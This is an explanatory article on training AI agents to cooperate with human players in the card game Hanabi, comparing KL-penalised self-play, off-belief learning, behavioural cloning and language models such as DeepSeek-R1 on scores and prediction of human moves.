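The agent without a penalty never lost all its lives either, so self-play, not the penalty, fixes this failure in the clone. The penalty keeps the agent's play human-like. Without it, or with a weight of only 0.01, the agents played well with copies of themselves but did worse with the original clone than two clones did together.

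The result also shows that the human prior lasted only when it was part of the training objective. All these agents started from the clone's weights, but after 20 billion steps without a penalty, they retained little of the human play.

### Where the penalty comes from

Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, introduced the method known as piKL, which also produced the best human models in the Minecraft study. In their version, the agent maximises its expected score minus λ × KL(agent ‖ clone), and λ can be any positive number. The best policy then has a simple form,

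*p*(*a*) ∝ *c*(*a*) × exp(*Q*(*a*) / λ),

where *Q*(*a*) is the expected score after action *a*. This is the Boltzmann formula with the clone's probabilities as starting weights.

Under this formula, the penalty preserves conventions but not blunders. Suppose the clone would play a doubtful card with probability 0.9 and discard it with probability 0.1, and λ is 1. If playing the card is expected to score 0.1 points less than discarding it, the agent still plays it 89% of the time. If playing it is expected to score 5 points less, because it may end the game, the probability falls to 6%. The agent keeps a human convention if switching to another would not improve its score.

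Jacob and colleagues first tested the idea in chess and Go by taking networks that imitate people and adding search, which looks several moves ahead. Search raised accuracy at predicting human moves from 53.2% to 54.3% for the Maia chess network for players rated 1900, and from 57.8% to 58.5% for a Go network trained on about 73,000 professional games. With some settings, the network with search won more than 90% of games against the network alone while still predicting human moves better. Strong players also look ahead, which a network that only imitates may not learn to do.

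They then extended the method to a version of the strategy game Diplomacy in which players move simultaneously and cannot exchange messages. The method predicted people's moves as accurately as imitation did and played much better. Dizdarević and colleagues write that Bakhtin and colleagues later used such a penalty to train a Diplomacy agent, and that Cornelisse and Vinitsky applied it to driving in 2024.

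### Scores with 1,000 training games

The table shows average scores with the human proxies and the cross-entropy on withheld human games. "Other-play" is a form of self-play that stops agents from relying on arbitrary conventions, such as using a red hint to mean "discard". The methods in the last two rows used the full data set, and their results show what entrants could aim for.

| Agent | Human games for training | Score, two players | Prediction error, two players | Score, three players | Prediction error, three players |
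|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning | None | 21.04 | 1.33 | – | – |
| Best response to a clone | 1,000 | 19.41 | 10.82 | 11.89 | 29.89 |
| Fictitious co-play | None | 14.01 | 3.52 | 11.55 | 5.97 |
| Other-play | None | 13.91 | 7.81 | 12.87 | 6.40 |
| Self-play with a KL penalty | 1,000 | 12.76 | 0.96 | 14.03 | 0.80 |
| Self-play | None | 10.16 | 12.60 | 6.34 | 8.60 |
| DeepSeek-R1, told the conventions | None | 9.91 | – | 14.62 | – |
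| DeepSeek-R1 | None | 5.43 | – | 14.38 | – |
| Clone | 1,000 | 2.12 | 0.86 | 3.31 | 0.70 |
| Best response to a clone | All | 22.59 | 5.00 | 18.80 | 7.53 |
| Human proxies with their own copies | All | 22.76 | 0.54 | 20.86 | 0.62 |

These scores give an unusually direct estimate of how much human data helps. The self-play agent and the best response used the same network design and training settings, so the main difference is that the best response trained with the clone. With two players, the first 1,000 human games added about 9 points, and the remaining 98,000 or so added about 3. The clone scored only 2.12 with the proxies but was still a useful practice partner, much like the weak clones in Overcooked.

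However, self-play can probably do better than 10.16. Reinforcement learning often includes an entropy bonus, which rewards an agent for keeping its choices varied. *High entropy leads to symmetry-equivariant policies in Dec-POMDPs* (2025) reports that separately trained Hanabi agents play very badly together when this bonus has a weight of 0.01, but almost as well as with their own copies when the weight is 0.05. The self-play agent in the challenge used 0.01. The higher weight might have added some of the 9 points without human data, though that study paired agents with one another and used a different network.

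The KL penalty, which worked well for the proxies, did much worse with 1,000 games. A clone trained on so few games predicted only 46% of human actions, so the penalty also tied the agent to many of the clone's mistakes. The agent practised only with copies of itself, while the best response practised with the clone. Cornelisse and colleagues later used the same kind of penalty to train a driving agent, and half an hour of recordings was enough, probably because avoiding a collision depends less on a shared code than reading a hint does.

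Fictitious co-play beat a clone-trained agent in the first Overcooked study that compared them, but in Hanabi it scored 5 points less. It trained with four versions of each of 36 self-play agents. Each agent may have developed its own conventions, and 36 arbitrary sets of conventions are unlikely to include the one humans use. The researchers trained the fictitious co-play agent only once, so the exact gap is uncertain, but the result still supports the idea that human data is more useful where conventions matter.

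### Off-belief learning

The best two-player agent used no human data. It was trained with off-belief learning, a method that Hengyuan Hu and others developed in 2021. In ordinary self-play, an agent interprets its partner's hints assuming that the partner uses the same signalling conventions, so an accidental pattern can reinforce itself until both rely on it. Off-belief learning prevents this by having the agent interpret past actions as if a fixed policy had chosen them, while assuming that future play will follow the policy it is learning.

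At level 1, the fixed policy acts at random, so a hint has almost no meaning beyond its literal content. At level 2, the fixed policy is the trained level-1 agent, and each further level builds on the one below.

Suppose a hint shows that a card is red and the red stack needs a 2. The card could be any of eight red cards, two of which are 2s, so a level-1 agent gives it a 25% chance of fitting and does not play it. But a level-1 agent still has a reason to give hints about playable cards, because a partner who learns both the colour and the number can play them safely. Say it gives this hint with probability 0.6 if the card is a red 2 and 0.1 if it is not. A level-2 agent that receives the hint applies Bayes' rule:

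0.25 × 0.6 / (0.25 × 0.6 + 0.75 × 0.1) = 67%.

If level-2 agents then become more selective, with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.02, a level-3 agent gives the card a 93% chance of being playable. The hint now means "play this card", although the agents never agreed on this. Each level follows from the one below, so separately trained agents should arrive at much the same conventions.

Fukushima and colleagues found this progression in five levels of trained agents. At level 1, cards failed 1.6 percentage points less often than the literal content of the hints predicted. At level 5, the difference was 21.7 points, close to the 26.2 for people. Agents at higher levels played cards that were riskier according to the literal content of the hints, yet fewer of those cards failed.

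The challenge's level-4 off-belief agent scored 21.04 with the proxies, which suggests that much of what people read into hints can be worked out by asking why a partner would give them. The proxies scored 1.7 points more when paired with copies of themselves, perhaps because they share conventions that an agent cannot work out this way, such as which card to discard. An agent might learn these conventions from a small set of human games. None of the agents in the challenge combined this kind of reasoning with human data, for example by fine-tuning an off-belief agent on the 1,000 games.

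The method needs less human data but a lot of computing. According to *High entropy leads to symmetry-equivariant policies in Dec-POMDPs*, training a two-player agent up to level 6 takes more than 240 hours on one graphics processor.

### Good predictors can be bad partners

With two players, the clone predicted human play best of all the agents limited to the released games, but it scored lowest. The best response to a clone had the second-highest score and the second-worst predictions. Only off-belief learning did fairly well at both scoring and prediction.

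The clone fails because a few mistakes can ruin a game of Hanabi. Suppose a team tries to play 27 cards in a game. If each has a 5% chance of failing, the team loses three lives, and so all its points, in 15% of games. If the chance of failing is 15%, this happens in 79% of games. A clone can predict most human actions and still misplay enough cards to lose nearly every game.

The best response has the opposite problem because it is trained to score points rather than to imitate people. When several hints are equally good, it may always choose the same one, which raises its cross-entropy but may not cause problems for its partner.

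### The ranking changes with three players

Among the limited agents, the best response ranked second with two players but fifth with three. Three-player clones lost most of their games even when trained on the full data set, so a clone trained on 1,000 games was probably a very poor practice partner. Using the full data set raised the best response's score by 7 points with three players, compared with 3 points with two. The KL-penalised agent did better than the best response with three players, perhaps because self-play taught it to avoid losing all its lives.

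In some three-player games, the entry also controls two of the three players. This helps agents that cooperate well with their own copies, so the score partly measures self-play.

DeepSeek-R1, a general language model not trained on Hanabi, came first. But it played only 100 games, while the other agents played 1,000 each. If its scores vary as much as their average and median suggest, the standard error is close to one point, so its 0.6-point lead over the KL-penalised agent could be chance. Off-belief learning is missing because no trained three-player agent was available at the time. Researchers have since trained one for the study of the entropy bonus.

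### From proxies to people

The two-player proxies gave a hint on 45% and 48% of the turns when they could, compared with 47% for people. In one game that Dizdarević and colleagues analysed move by move, 88% of the moves followed the conventions. But they did not test the proxies in play with people, which they call the ultimate validation. The score of 22.59 for the best response trained on all the data may also overstate how well it would do with real people, because its practice partner learned from the same games as the proxies, an advantage that off-belief learning did not have.

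An earlier experiment shows how much real partners can differ. In *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained a clone on about 235,000 two-player games from the general board-game website BoardGameArena, where the average score was 15.9. They then compared a best response to this clone with an agent that used KL penalties in its human model, its training and its search during play. Each of 56 volunteers played one game with each agent and one with a human expert.

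| Volunteer's skill | Volunteers | With a human expert | With the best response to a clone | With the KL-penalised agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 17 | 9.1 | 14.8 | 14.5 |
| Intermediate | 23 | 14.6 | 19.5 | 18.5 |
| Expert | 14 | 23.1 | 16.9 | 19.3 |
| All, including two newcomers | 56 | 14.5 | 16.7 | 17.2 |

The best response had scored 23.2 with its own clone, over 6 points more than with these volunteers. The beginners account for some of the difference, but the best response still averaged only 21.2 in a second experiment, where experts played up to 20 games. The KL-penalised agent averaged 22.2 with the experts, but its lead was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.097), and neither was the difference between the two agents with the mixed group. Hu and colleagues name the large amount of human data their method needs as its main limitation, and the later score of 12.76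 with 1,000 games shows that this limitation is serious.

The table also shows the risk of learning from one community. Human experts did very well with one another and poorly with beginners, who don't know their conventions. All the games in the challenge follow the H-Group conventions. Dizdarević and colleagues argue that players mix these techniques according to their skill, so the data still contains a variety of styles. But an agent that excels in the challenge could, like the human experts, be a poor partner for casual players. The challenge would not reveal this, because its proxies learned from the same community.

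### Language models that play Hanabi

The H-Group conventions are written down, so a language model can learn them without any recorded games. When Dizdarević and colleagues added the basic ones to DeepSeek-R1's instructions, its two-player score rose from 5.4 to 9.9, although the model still lost all its lives in at least half the games. With three players, the conventions made almost no difference.

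This was a weak test of what language models can do. DeepSeek-R1 dates from early 2025, and much more capable models have appeared since. The researchers' published three-player instructions also mistakenly swap two counts, giving the team 3 hint tokens and 8 lives, though elsewhere they correctly end the game after three lost lives.

Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, tested 17 language models in games with two to five players. The best models averaged about 15 to 18 points, compared with roughly 18 to 23 for experienced people. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 14.2 with two players and simple instructions, against 5.4 in the challenge. Most of this gap could come from Ramesh and colleagues letting teams keep their points after losing all their lives, and from each model mostly playing with copies of itself.

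When they did mix models, the team scored higher than the weaker model playing with copies of itself, but lower than the stronger model playing with copies of itself. Language models may cope better with unfamiliar partners than self-play agents do because they learn from overlapping collections of human writing and so interpret hints in similar ways. Ramesh and colleagues also fine-tuned a small model on games and move ratings from larger models, without human games, and its score rose by up to 156%. They did not test the models with the challenge's proxies, so the study does not show how well the models would follow human players' conventions.
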